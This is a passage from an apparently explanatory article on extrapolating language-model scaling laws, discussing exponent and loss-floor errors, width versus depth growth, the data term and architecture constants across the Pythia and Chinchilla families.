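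Small differences in the exponent matter more the further a fit is extrapolated. With Farseer's free exponent of 0.30, halving the size term takes about ten times the parameters, compared with eight times for an exponent of 1/3. Reducing the term to an eighth takes 1,024 times the parameters instead of 512.

Errors in the estimated floor matter more as models improve. In the earlier example of a true w^(−0.8) law, the 1/w curve fitted between widths of 1,024 and 4,096 would predict a width term of 0.060 at 16,384, including the error in the fitted floor, when the true value is 0.041. A forecaster using this curve would conclude that the gains from width were nearly exhausted when a fair amount remained. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore estimate the floor at 1.785 with separate width and depth terms and 1.762 with a single size term. The difference of 0.023 is negligible for small models but is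 8% of the reducible loss in the fourth row of the table.

A forecast must also specify whether width, depth or data will grow. In the table, making the first model infinitely wide lowers its loss by only 0.19, because its depth and data stay the same. Liu and colleagues note that developers have widened models up to about 70 billion parameters but have mainly added layers beyond that. A width law fitted to smaller models therefore predicts little about the next ones. Forecasts for those models depend more on the depth exponent, which is less certain.

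Liu and Gore argue that the data term reflects the number of training steps rather than the amount of distinct text, in which case training repeatedly on the same text could continue to lower the loss. Fits to models that saw each token about once cannot separate the two, so forecasts of how soon a shortage of text will slow progress depend on an assumption that these data do not test.

The constants can change even if the exponents do not. Halving both c_w and c_d through a better architecture would lower the loss as much as using eight times as many parameters. Liu and Gore's estimates differ between families, with a best width-to-depth ratio of about 37 for Pythia and 64 for Chinchilla, although the uncertainties are large. A curve fitted to one family can therefore be used to forecast the loss of larger models only if they are built and trained in the same way.
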